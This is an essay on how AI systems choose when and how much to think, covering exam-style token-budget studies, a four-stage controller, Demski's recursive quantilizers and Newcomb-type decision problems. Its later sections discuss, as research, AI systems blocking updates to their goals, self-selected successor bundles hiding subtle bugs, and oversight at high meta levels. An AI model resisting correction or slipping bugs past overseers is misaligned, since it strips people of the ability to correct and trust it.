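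Instructions in ordinary language also affect how often the model thinks. Anthropic suggests telling the model to use extended thinking only when it will meaningfully improve the answer, and to respond directly when in doubt. This instruction is a rough verbal version of the value of computation. It counts as an explicit standard because it is part of the text the model processes.

It is less clear that the model applies the instruction *as* a standard. Anthropic warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording and advises developers to measure it on their own requests. An agent that consulted a rule about when thinking is worthwhile would presumably follow a paraphrase just as well. Sensitivity to wording suggests the phrases work at least partly as triggers, though people also respond differently to different phrasings of the same advice.

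The model's default habits presumably come from training, but Anthropic doesn't say in the guide how it produced them or how often they lead to good choices. The process it describes doesn't require a way to test answers, since the model can judge that a question looks complicated even if nobody could confirm an answer.

### Which questions get the thought

Researchers have found that models waste reasoning on some questions and neglect others. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) cite a paper on overthinking by Xingyu Chen and colleagues with the sum "2+3=?" in its title. Such studies usually look at one question at a time. Fan and colleagues instead gave models whole exams, in which more thought about one question left less for the others.

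Fan and colleagues tested seven models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V4, on exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The model could see how many points each question was worth and had a single token budget for the whole exam. It could answer in any order, skip questions or return to them.

The models mostly worked through the questions in order. In 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's position and the tokens it received was −0.48, so later questions tended to get fewer tokens. The correlation between a question's point value and its tokens was only 0.11. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest. In one version of the ten-question exams, 32% of all tokens went to questions that the same model still got wrong when it had up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone.

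Harder questions received more tokens, but the effect weakened from 0.33 to 0.11 as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models react to difficulty once they are working on a question and don't plan for it beforehand. The two DeepSeek models did well when the easiest questions came first and carried the most points. When the same questions came in the opposite order, the models' scores fell by 16 to 19 points on average, because they still mostly began at the top.

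Asking the models to plan only partly helped. In the longest exams, the five smaller models spread their effort more evenly, doing substantial work on 54% of the questions instead of 40%, but their effort depended even less on how many points each question was worth. All seven models scored an average of 5 points lower in these exams than when they answered each question separately with an equal share, a twentieth, of the budget. Part of that gap may arise because handling many questions in one text is difficult.

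These results are good evidence that a model can reason well about a question and still be poor at choosing questions. They don't cover the strongest commercial models, and the researchers had to use the position of each question's number in the text to estimate how many tokens the question received. The models chose questions mainly by their order on the page, which is a poor implicit standard. It might come from training on one problem at a time, where a model never has to leave a problem for a better one.

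### A separate controller

If a model chooses badly while working on a problem, one remedy is to separate the choosing from the work. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a controller that decides what to compute and workers that carry out the computations. The same language model plays both roles, with different instructions.

The controller works in cycles of four stages:

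1. It assesses the workers' latest results and updates a short account of progress.
2. It proposes possible next steps without any information about the remaining budget, so that expensive ideas get a hearing.
3. It evaluates each proposal's expected gain against its cost and rates its value as high, medium or low.
4. It dispatches workers with instructions and selected earlier results, or submits an answer.

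For example, a worker might produce a proof with one unverified step. The controller could then submit the proof as it is, start a new one, or have another worker check that step.

Dahal and colleagues compared this system with a direct controller, which has the same workers but chooses each action in a single call, based on the full history of the run. They used three models and four benchmarks: 30 olympiad-level proofs, 120 visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), 507 long reasoning problems (LongCoT-mini), and 200 tasks of rebuilding a program from its behaviour and documentation (ProgramBench). Both systems could make up to 100 language model calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench, including the controller's calls. The percentages below give the direct controller's score, then the four-stage controller's.

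| Model | Proofs | ARC-AGI-2 | LongCoT-mini | ProgramBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The four-stage controller did better in all twelve comparisons, but some of the gains are tiny. With the controller, Opus 4.8 solved three more ARC-AGI-2 puzzles out of 120. Dahal and colleagues don't claim that every difference is statistically significant.

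The two systems had the same budgets, but on ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, the direct controller stopped after using about 18% of its calls, while the four-stage controller used nearly all of its calls across the three models. Some of the four-stage controller's advantage may therefore come from persistence, but persistence alone doesn't seem to explain it. With Opus 4.8, the direct controller roughly doubled its calls as its budget rose from 400 to 1,200, yet its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%.

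Control itself takes computation. A cycle uses at least four calls before any worker starts, so a budget of 100 calls allows at most 20 cycles with one worker each. On ProgramBench with a budget of 400 calls, the four-stage controller with Opus 4.8 scored 56.6%, while the direct controller scored 62.7%. The four-stage controller also did worse on the chess problems in LongCoT-mini. A preliminary look at those runs suggested that further checking had unsettled answers that were already correct.

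The designers wrote an explicit standard into the controller's instructions. On the reasoning benchmarks, they tell it to break ties between valuable options by preferring the one that resolves the most open questions, then the one that is expected to gain the most per call, then the one that adds the most variety. On ProgramBench, where the score depends on passing tests, they tell it to treat tidying up code that already passes as low value and to allow ugly code if it works.

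The workers can partly test a rebuilt program by running it and the original and comparing the results. They have no such test for a proof, so the controller judges the reasoning itself. It is instructed to check whether every step holds and whether the reasoning relies on anything unjustified, and to continue if it has any doubt, because workers often express high confidence in answers that contain a subtle error. As a result, it tends to keep going until the budget runs out.

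The controller's judgements were often better than the workers' own. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the proofs, the workers' confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time (counting a tie as half). The difference was smaller with the other two models. Dahal and colleagues changed the stages, the memory and the length of the history together, so their results don't establish how much of the benefit came from rating options explicitly.

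### Starting from psychology

Researchers who use the value of computation take computations as given and derive good habits of thought from the benefits of those computations and the resources they use. They might explain the feeling that a name is on the tip of your tongue as a signal that further searching is likely to be worthwhile. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) instead treats such feelings as basic and turns psychologists' descriptions of them into algorithms.

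Oh and Gobet's motivation is that most systems start generating an answer immediately and check it afterwards. They cite a finding that models which begin with a poor approach lose nearly 20% in performance and seldom recover. In the psychologist John Flavell's theory, thinkers first monitor the task by recalling what they know about their own abilities, the type of task and the available strategies, and by getting a sense of how hard the task feels. They then choose a strategy, carry it out, and evaluate the result, for example by asking whether it is coherent and plausible. What they learn affects how they monitor later tasks.

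Oh and Gobet also formalise a theory by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, in which a learner sets a target before studying and then compares their progress with it. Someone who wants to remember 80% of a list of words next week, and adds a quarter to that figure to allow for forgetting, will study until they know the whole list, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

This approach preserves details that a cost-benefit analysis might leave out, but Oh and Gobet present no experiments and don't argue that these mechanisms are the best ones. The approach also doesn't provide independent support for a prior notion of good thought, because Flavell's thinker consults its knowledge of strategies first only because his theory assumes that knowledge. As Oh and Gobet point out, the theory doesn't specify how the thinker learns from failed strategies or repeated practice. It also includes no explicit memory of earlier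 cycles, so a thinker built exactly as it specifies could keep working on a question that has no test for answers without noticing that it had failed many times.

### Deciding or carrying out a policy

A system can decide to think even if training or a designer had already determined how it would respond. Natural selection and upbringing shape people's habits of thought, and we don't usually conclude that people never decide. It is more useful to ask whether a system compares alternatives when it selects a computation than how it acquired its policy.

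Bayesian metalevel policy search compares its options, because it scores each possible computation and stops if none scores above zero. The controller that lists and rates possible next steps also compares options, although it can't decide to skip the rating, since its designers built it into every cycle. A component that stops latent reasoning is more like a thermostat. It calculates a probability of stopping at each step, and whether that counts as comparing two options seems to depend on the definition.

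It is hard to tell from a single response whether a language model that sometimes skips its reasoning estimated the benefit of thinking or reacted to a superficial feature, such as the length of the question. One way to find out is to change the benefit of thinking and keep everything else the same. Fan and colleagues did this by changing how many points each question was worth, and the models' effort hardly changed. Those models appear to choose between questions by following a policy of starting at the top, though they could still be making a real choice about when to stop work on each one.

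The argument covers only systems that choose their computations. It does not cover a model that merely carries out a policy, even one that can solve difficult mathematics problems. A system that compares alternatives uses a ranking that exists before the chosen computation produces its output, as the second and third premises require. But designers supplied the ranking or the reward behind it in every system here, so we cannot tell from them whether an agent could begin without one.

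These systems provide better evidence about the fourth premise, that ranking computations presupposes a standard for their outputs. The reward that De Sabbata and colleagues used has no term for sound reasoning. A meaningless text would earn as much as a valid argument of the same length if it made the right answer equally likely. Dahal and colleagues wrote a standard for reasoning into the instructions for their controller, which had to judge proofs without an answer test. But a system may not need such a standard even when it can't check its answers, since the direct controller has no separate stage for judging earlier work and still scored between 78% and 93% on the same proofs. The models could already choose useful computations to a large extent, and the more elaborate controller raised their scores by 4 points on average.

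## Systems that can revise their own standard of good thinking

A controller that rates its possible next steps follows instructions that its designers wrote and that it can't rewrite. People can revise their standards. A philosopher who measures progress by counting refuted definitions, for example, may decide that this is a poor measure and adopt another. So even if an agent needs some standard before its first chosen thought, it need not keep that standard forever. But to reject the old standard, the agent has to judge it, and it may have only that same standard to judge it by.

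### Examining a mind with the same mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* begins with someone who believes the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far. To justify assuming that the future will be like the past, this person might appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of using the simplest theory that fits the facts. Asked why they trust Occam's razor, they might say it has worked before, which again assumes that the future will be like the past.

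Probability theory doesn't provide a neutral starting point, because the same evidence can move two people in opposite directions if they start with different assumptions. Suppose two people see nine balls drawn from an urn, three red and six white. Before the draws, both thought the probability of drawing a red ball was 1/2. If the first person initially thought every proportion of red balls was equally likely, their probability that the next ball is red is now 4/11. If the second thought the urn started with ten balls of each colour, theirs is 7/11, because seven of the eleven remaining balls are red.

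Yudkowsky also imagines beings who think that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they reason in a way that never seems to work, they give what is, by their standard, an excellent reason, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

Yudkowsky advises people to keep examining their principles with the minds they have now, since they have no others. They can ask how well Occam's razor works in practice, or whether the universe looks like one in which it would work. They can also ask where human brains came from. Natural selection shaped brains for life on the savanna and not for mathematics, which is a reason to doubt them, but it would have quickly eliminated brains that reasoned like the imaginary beings, so they deserve some trust. If a principle does badly in this examination, people should change it and then re-examine everything using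 the new one.

This looks circular, and Yudkowsky tries to explain how it differs from a bad circle. A sheet of paper could contain two sentences, "everything on this sheet is true" and "a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams". Someone who believed the sheet could not explain how the number came to match any real atom. Someone who believes the Bible because of its own claim to be true is in a similar position, since any reason to doubt the Bible is also a reason to doubt that claim. Still, people do start to lose their faith while they are religious, for instance when they notice that their prayers go unanswered.

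That last example is the most persuasive part of the reply. Examining a standard by using it can still reveal mistakes in it. But this isn't enough to make the examination trustworthy, because the imaginary beings could revise their rule too. They would keep it while it failed, but if it began to work, they would conclude from its successes that it was about to fail and drop it.

So the charge of circularity is correct about justification, because nobody can use self-examination to prove their standards to a person who doubts all of them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't expect to see a justification that starts from nothing. The charge is less serious for revision, because a starting standard can contain many mistakes and still help an agent find them, provided that evidence tends to move the agent in the right direction. This requirement is much weaker than having a correct notion of good thought,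 and an implicit standard could meet it.

### Learning from unreliable teachers

An agent can also learn from other people's corrections, though these may be wrong as well. Demski's 2020 research agenda, *Learning Normativity*, addresses how a system could learn what it ought to do, including how it ought to think, when it can't fully trust any of its feedback. Children learn their first language under these conditions. They hear sentences with mistakes, a teacher or a dictionary can be wrong, and nobody can state all the rules of grammar. Yet almost everyone learns to tell correct usage from mistakes.

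Suppose a teacher says a piece of reasoning is probably sound. The learner could adopt the teacher's probability, say 0.9, whatever it believed before. Or it could treat the verdict as evidence of a certain strength. If the teacher is nine times as likely to give this verdict on sound reasoning as on unsound reasoning, a learner that began at 0.5 moves to 0.9, but one that had reason to begin at 0.1 moves only to 0.5. The second method has the advantage that the teacher needs to judge only the strength of the evidence, not the probability the learner should end up with.

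Demski also wants the system to be able to reinterpret feedback. It might learn that its teacher's judgement is worse right before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means unusual and sometimes means bad. But if the system can revise its interpretation of feedback, designers can't give it one permanent loss function, a formula that scores how bad each result is. They could let the system learn what people value, but they would then have to specify how it should learn this. They could let it learn how to learn, but that would need another specification. Demski thinks each step gains something but leaves a new problem of the same kind.

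Some mistakes are also hard to correct by grading answers. Suppose a system learns from rewards that a person gives by pressing a button. The hypothesis that rewards come from the button predicts them at least as well as the hypothesis that they come from doing what the person wants, because the button delivers them. More rewards won't teach the system to prefer the second hypothesis. A teacher could correct the mistake with process-level feedback, by telling the system that treating the button as the goal is a bad way to think.

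The teacher needs to do more than delete bad hypotheses one at a time. If three of ten equally probable hypotheses share a flaw, deleting one of the three raises each of the other nine from 10% to about 11%. That includes the two remaining flawed ones, which the teacher presumably wanted the system to trust less. Demski points out that Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program, has this defect.

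The teacher must also be able to see how the system reasons, but a language model's reasoning text may not describe the process that produces its answer.

### Why an overseer remains unexamined

Adding a second level to the system, which learns from the teacher's criticisms which first-level hypotheses to distrust, does not solve the problem, as Demski explains in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*. The second level has its own hypotheses about which kinds of reasoning are bad, and without some special reason to trust them, they are as likely to be harmful as those on the first level.

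Suppose the teacher marks twenty pieces of reasoning, and the bad ones all contain an unjustified step and also happen to be long. A second-level hypothesis that rejects unjustified steps fits all twenty marks, and so does one that rejects long arguments. More marks might eventually distinguish the two, but the teacher can't tell the system that length is the wrong reason to reject an argument. A third level would make this possible, but then the teacher couldn't criticise the third level. However many levels are added, the last one still belongs to the system's boundary, the methods it has not tested.

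Demski therefore asks for feedback on the whole process, so that people can criticise any part of the system that adapts, including the part that handles criticism. One commenter on *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* thought a few people working part-time might manage this within a few years. The system would log its thoughts, and a component would read the log, judge the thoughts and modify the system, occasionally including itself. The commenter worried that the component might remove its own ability to make further good changes.

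Demski agreed that the obstacle might not take years to overcome but thought it was unclear how such a system should form its beliefs. Each hypothesis would include a claim about how to judge hypotheses, so the system's trust in a hypothesis could depend on how much it already trusted that hypothesis.

For example, suppose hypotheses A and B each have one point to divide between the two of them. The system repeatedly sets its trust in each hypothesis to the average of the ratings that hypothesis receives, weighted by its current trust in the hypothesis giving each rating. If each hypothesis gives itself the whole point, trust never changes, so a system that starts with 70% of its trust in A stays at 70%. If A gives itself the whole point but B splits its point equally, trust in A rises from 70% to 85%, then to 92.5%, and approaches 100%. This happens because A rates itself higher than B rates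 itself, regardless of whether A's advice is good.

### Recursive quantilization

In *Learning Normativity*, Demski sketches a system built from quantilizers that is meant to allow feedback at every level. A quantilizer needs a value function, which ranks options; a safe distribution, a way of picking options at random that seldom leads to catastrophe; and an optimisation strength, which determines how selective it is. Suppose the safe distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely plans, one of them catastrophic, and the strength is set to the top 10%. The quantilizer picks at random from the 100 highest-ranked plans. Even if the value function wrongly ranks the catastrophic plan first, the chance of picking it is only 1 in 100, whereas a system that always took the highest-ranked plan would pick it every time.

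Designers normally have to supply all three of these inputs. In recursive quantilization, the process selects them itself. Each candidate is a bundle with four parts: an output for the user, a value function, a safe distribution and an optimisation strength. The process then works like this:

1. Start with some probability distribution over bundles.
2. Draw three bundles. Take the value function from the first, the safe distribution from the second and the strength from the third.
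3. Use the safe distribution to propose new bundles, rank these with the value function, and choose one at random from the top fraction set by the strength.
4. Repeat the draw many times, which produces a new distribution over bundles, and run the next round on that distribution.
5. Stop when another round would leave the distribution unchanged, then draw a bundle and give its output to the user.

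A distribution is stationary if another round would not change it. Many distributions are stationary, and some of them are terrible, just as any division of trust between two self-confident hypotheses was stable. People steer the process through its starting point. When they object to a bundle, the system lowers its confidence in the starting distributions that tend to produce bundles like it. They can object to an output, to a value function, or to the way one value function ranks others. Value functions can also inspect the code of other bundles and give a low rank to any whose reasoning looks suspicious.

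Demski admits that the system has two main failures. The more serious is that it can't reinterpret feedback. Designers decide how an objection changes the system's confidence in each starting distribution, and the change is permanent. If the system later learns that its teacher is unreliable before lunch, this doesn't directly change how it responds to the teacher's feedback from that time of day.

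The other failure occurs at the start, when no earlier bundle has selected the bundles in use. Suppose most of them are harmful and tend to select successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs. The original bundles soon disappear, and the bugs remain. If people then object to bundles like the originals, this has no effect, because the stationary distribution doesn't contain any. People could rule out particular starting bundles, but the system would learn little from this, since it could not trace those bundles to a bad habit of selection. Demski would like to represent the system's uncertainty directly as uncertainty about stationary distributions, but knows of no way to find those distributions without running code that might be harmful.

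A commenter suggested another way to make the top level revisable. The system would treat its own source code as a message from its designers, who presumably chose the code because they expected it to work well. It could then recognise a bug as a mistake in the message. Demski objected that designers would have to build in a particular model of communication, and the system might always be limited by it. The commenter largely agreed.

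In the sequel, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, people supply both the starting distribution and the first value function. That function applies their feedback literally, while later rounds may interpret it with more understanding. People can therefore always influence the first round, even if the later system's interpretation would have discounted their objection.

Another problem is that the limit on risk weakens each time the process is repeated. If the chance of catastrophe under the safe distribution is at most $c$, and the quantilizer picks from the top fraction $q$, the chance after one round is at most $c/q$. In the example with 1,000 plans, this is 0.001/0.1, or 1%. If the result serves as the safe distribution for another round, the limit rises to 10%, and after a third round it reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. Demski suggests requiring each new system to reduce the risk,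 for example by half. Risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on would add up to at most 2%. But earlier systems have to estimate these risks, and one bad estimate could be catastrophic.

### Can people correct the higher levels?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed both proposals, doubts that people can give good feedback at high meta levels. People who think about how to think often miss considerations that would be obvious to them in a particular case. It is easy to say that an answer is wrong, harder to say how a system should interpret that remark, and harder still to say how it should learn to interpret such remarks.

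In the discussion of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Shah asked whether Demski would be content with five levels if people couldn't give feedback at the sixth. Demski replied that the system should generalise to levels where it receives no feedback. Some advice, such as how to reason about probabilities, applies at every level. And if people fail at the sixth level only because they can't keep so much in mind, the system should work out what they would say with a better working memory. Demski conceded that this needs care, because the most obvious way to extrapolate people's behaviour to the sixth level is to copy their confusion.

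Shah also asked whether the order of the feedback matters. If it does, bad early feedback could teach the system to ignore everything that comes later. If it doesn't, the system apparently can't use early feedback to understand later feedback better. Demski proposed restarting training whenever new feedback arrives. In the first round the system would take all the feedback literally, in the next it would reinterpret all of it, and so on. Shah was not persuaded, and the discussion ended without agreement.

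Demski seems right that restarting every time would remove the effect of order, though it would be impractical, as Demski says. The first reading would still have an effect, because if the literal reading causes a serious error in the first round, every restart begins with that error until people find feedback that corrects it even when taken literally.

### Thinking that would change the standard

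An agent working alone has no teacher to tell it whether a change is an improvement. Suppose a philosopher studies numbers by looking for counterexamples to definitions. They could instead spend a month asking what people need numbers for, which they expect would change both their method and their view of what counts as progress. By their present standard, their current method scores 10 and the new method scores 7. By the standard they would have afterwards, the current method scores 5 and the new one 12. Spending the month subtracts 1 by either standard.

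The value-of-computation formula gives 7 − 10 − 1, or −4, if the philosopher uses the present standard, and 12 − 5 − 1, or 6, if they use the later one. Averaging the two gives 1, but the average has no clear meaning because the standards may use different units. Tripling every number on the present standard doesn't change how it ranks anything, but it changes the average to −3.

The main reason to use the present standard is that it is the one the philosopher has when deciding. The later standard would also justify too many changes. A drug could make the philosopher care only about counting blades of grass. By the resulting standard, counting grass might score 1,000 and philosophy nothing, but that is no reason to take the drug. A new method usually scores highly by the standard that comes with it, so the score of 12 is weak evidence on its own.

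But an agent that judges every change by its present standard may protect a bad standard. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes this problem in AI training, where many partially learned goals give a system an incentive to avoid having them changed further. The philosopher will also know more after the month, having tried both approaches. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar conflict between an agent and a more intelligent successor that it builds. The agent wants a successor that will not turn its intelligence against the agent, but the successor then has to respect the goals of something less intelligent, easy to manipulate and possibly confused about what the world contains. If the agent's standard rests on such a confusion, a successor that follows it exactly will repeat the mistake.

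The conflict is easier to handle if the philosopher treats the present standard as an estimate of something further, such as how much a method adds to their understanding of numbers. Suppose both sets of scores are estimates on that scale, and the philosopher gives probability $p$ to the later ones being right. The month is then worth

$$7p-3(1-p)-1=10p-4,$$

so it is worthwhile if $p$ is above 0.4. The philosopher might put $p$ at 0.6 for a month of reading and argument, and near zero for the drug. If $p$ were 1, there would be little reason to wait, since the philosopher could adopt the later standard immediately.

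On this approach, the system uses its present standard to judge how much the thinking is worth, but that standard includes an estimate of how likely it is to be mistaken and of which ways of changing it are reliable. This seems to be the best answer for an agent that regards its standard as fallible. It doesn't help an agent whose standard is a final aim, because there is nothing further that standard could be wrong about.

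Small changes can also add up. Each new standard might be acceptable under the one before it, even though the tenth would have been unacceptable under the first. One suggestion in the discussion of *Recursive Quantilizers II* is to stop unless the next system is better than the current one and all earlier ones. But if this comparison uses the latest standard, it may not reveal that anything has gone wrong.

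### When others predict the agent

Thinking can do harm even if it doesn't change the agent's standard of good thinking. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box and either $1 million or nothing in an opaque one. It puts in the million only if it predicts that the agent will take just the opaque box. In a variant called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor predicted. A post titled *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* describes this as a type of problem where more computing power appears to hurt. It quotes Gary Drescher's statement of the problem and credits a formal model to Vladimir Slepnev.

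Suppose the agent works out the prediction before it chooses. The money is already in place, so whatever the prediction is, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one, and the agent takes both. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent fully, but it can follow this short argument, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent were instead going to take only the opaque box without working out the prediction, and the predictor could tell, the agent would get $1 million. On this comparison, the calculation has a value of −$999,000, even if it takes no time or effort.

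Good's theorem about free evidence rules this out only if looking doesn't affect how well any action turns out, because its proof uses the same probabilities for an agent that looks and one that doesn't. But with a good predictor, the opaque box almost certainly contains the million if the agent will choose without calculating, and almost certainly doesn't if the agent will calculate first and take both boxes.

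Pruss (2026) gives a more ordinary example of the same assumption failing. Someone may bet tomorrow that a car has more than 10 gallons of petrol in it, and can start the engine today to read the gauge. Starting the engine uses petrol, which makes the bet less favourable, and that loss can outweigh the benefit of knowing the reading.

Starting the engine uses up petrol, but calculating a prediction after the predictor has filled the boxes doesn't make the money vanish. Causal decision theorists, who judge an action only by its effects, can therefore deny that the calculation does harm at that stage. They would take both boxes anyway. But they should agree that it does harm if the agent commits to calculating before the predictor inspects it, since the commitment then affects what goes into the box.

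Evidential decision theorists judge an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action, so they can count the calculation as harmful even after the contents of the boxes are fixed. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. Evidential decision theory recommends not looking, because an agent that looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, which makes looking evidence that the opaque box is empty.

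In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem may be false and that one should instead make one's act depend on the answer to a question. They think looking first is rational only when it is a way to do this, so it isn't rational for an agent that will take both boxes whatever it finds.

The agent may not have to give up thinking. *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* is a discussion of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it received its information. One commenter recommends thinking for as long as possible, but deciding as early as is sensible how to use the results. For example, an agent could decide in advance that if it finds a proof that the predictor expects it to take both boxes, it will take only one. This would make the proof's conclusion false,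 so the predictor is less likely to find such a proof.

The same reply applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. An agent could adopt the policy of working out the other player's choice and copying it. The other player then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it does better to cooperate, provided it can tell what the policy is. The agent has to think long enough to discover this policy, but it must adopt it before proving what the other player will do. Otherwise it will treat the other player's choice as a fact that its policy can't influence. It is far from clear how to strike this balance, according to the reply, which presents the solution to Agent Simulates Predictor as speculation.

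An agent that can revise its standards may have trouble keeping to such a policy. After working out the prediction, it can again argue that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. If the predictor expects this argument to change the agent's mind, it leaves the opaque box empty. The policy is therefore useful only if the agent will not revise it because of that argument, even though it may be right to revise many other policies after further thought.

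The harmful calculation is also perfectly accurate. A standard that graded thoughts by accuracy would rate it highly, so this case is further evidence against the premise that ranking computations means ranking them by the quality of their outputs.

### What a designer has to decide

The designer of a system that can revise its own reasoning has to decide what is fixed at the start, what the system may revise, and what evidence can justify a revision. The proposals divide these up differently:

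| Proposal | Fixed at the start | Open to revision | Evidence for a revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-examination | No principle, though the starting mind carries out the first examination | Any principle | Whatever the current mind finds convincing |
| Recursive quantilization | The selection process and the way feedback changes it | Value functions, safe distributions and strengths | Human feedback on any of these |
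| The sequel | A literal first reading of feedback | Later readings | All the feedback, read again after each restart |
| A list of approved situations | A safe fallback | The list | People's tests of the system |
| A goal that accepts updates | A channel for requesting changes | The goal | Requests through the channel |

Shah suggested the list of approved situations in the discussion of *Recursive Quantilizers II*. The system acts on its own judgement only in situations on the list and otherwise does something safe. If the list is too short, the system fails at tasks it could have done, which people can notice and correct. Shah would accept methods that stop working at some level of ability, as long as people can see the failure and repair the methods. Demski worries that a system may be more capable than its designers thought, so that their tools for checking it no longer work.

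The goal that makes a system accept updates comes from *Corrigibility Transformation*. Roughly, the system scores each option by the reward it would expect if it could prevent updates without losing any reward. Suppose a task is worth 10 by the system's present goal, a coming update would reduce this to 4, and blocking the update would subtract 1. An ordinary system blocks the update, because 9 is more than 4. With the transformed goal, the system scores the task at 10 if it leaves the update channel alone and 9 if it blocks the update, so it leaves the channel alone. The people who control the channel decide whether the system's present or later standard should be used to judge the change, so the system doesn't have to. The designer has to choose those people and decide how the system can recognise a genuine request.

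Even testing a revision can be dangerous. *Learning Normativity* notes that a straightforward system has to run a candidate way of reasoning to evaluate it, and a harmful candidate might do damage while it runs. Giving the candidate a very low probability doesn't prevent this if the system runs it anyway. The designer may therefore need to set some fixed limits on what a candidate can do during a test, however promising it looks.

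The rule for weighing evidence is probably the hardest to leave open to revision. Yudkowsky's imaginary beings could have the same record of successes and failures as anyone else and still draw the opposite conclusion. If a system adopted their rule, later evidence would tend to make the system worse. A designer could allow changes to the rule only when both the old rule and an independent check support them, such as a test of whether the new rule predicts better on records the system has not seen. No such check exists for a question like what a number is. For such questions, the designer can rely on people's judgements of the reasoning, which have the weaknesses Shah describes, or keep the system's old standard without knowing whether it was any better.
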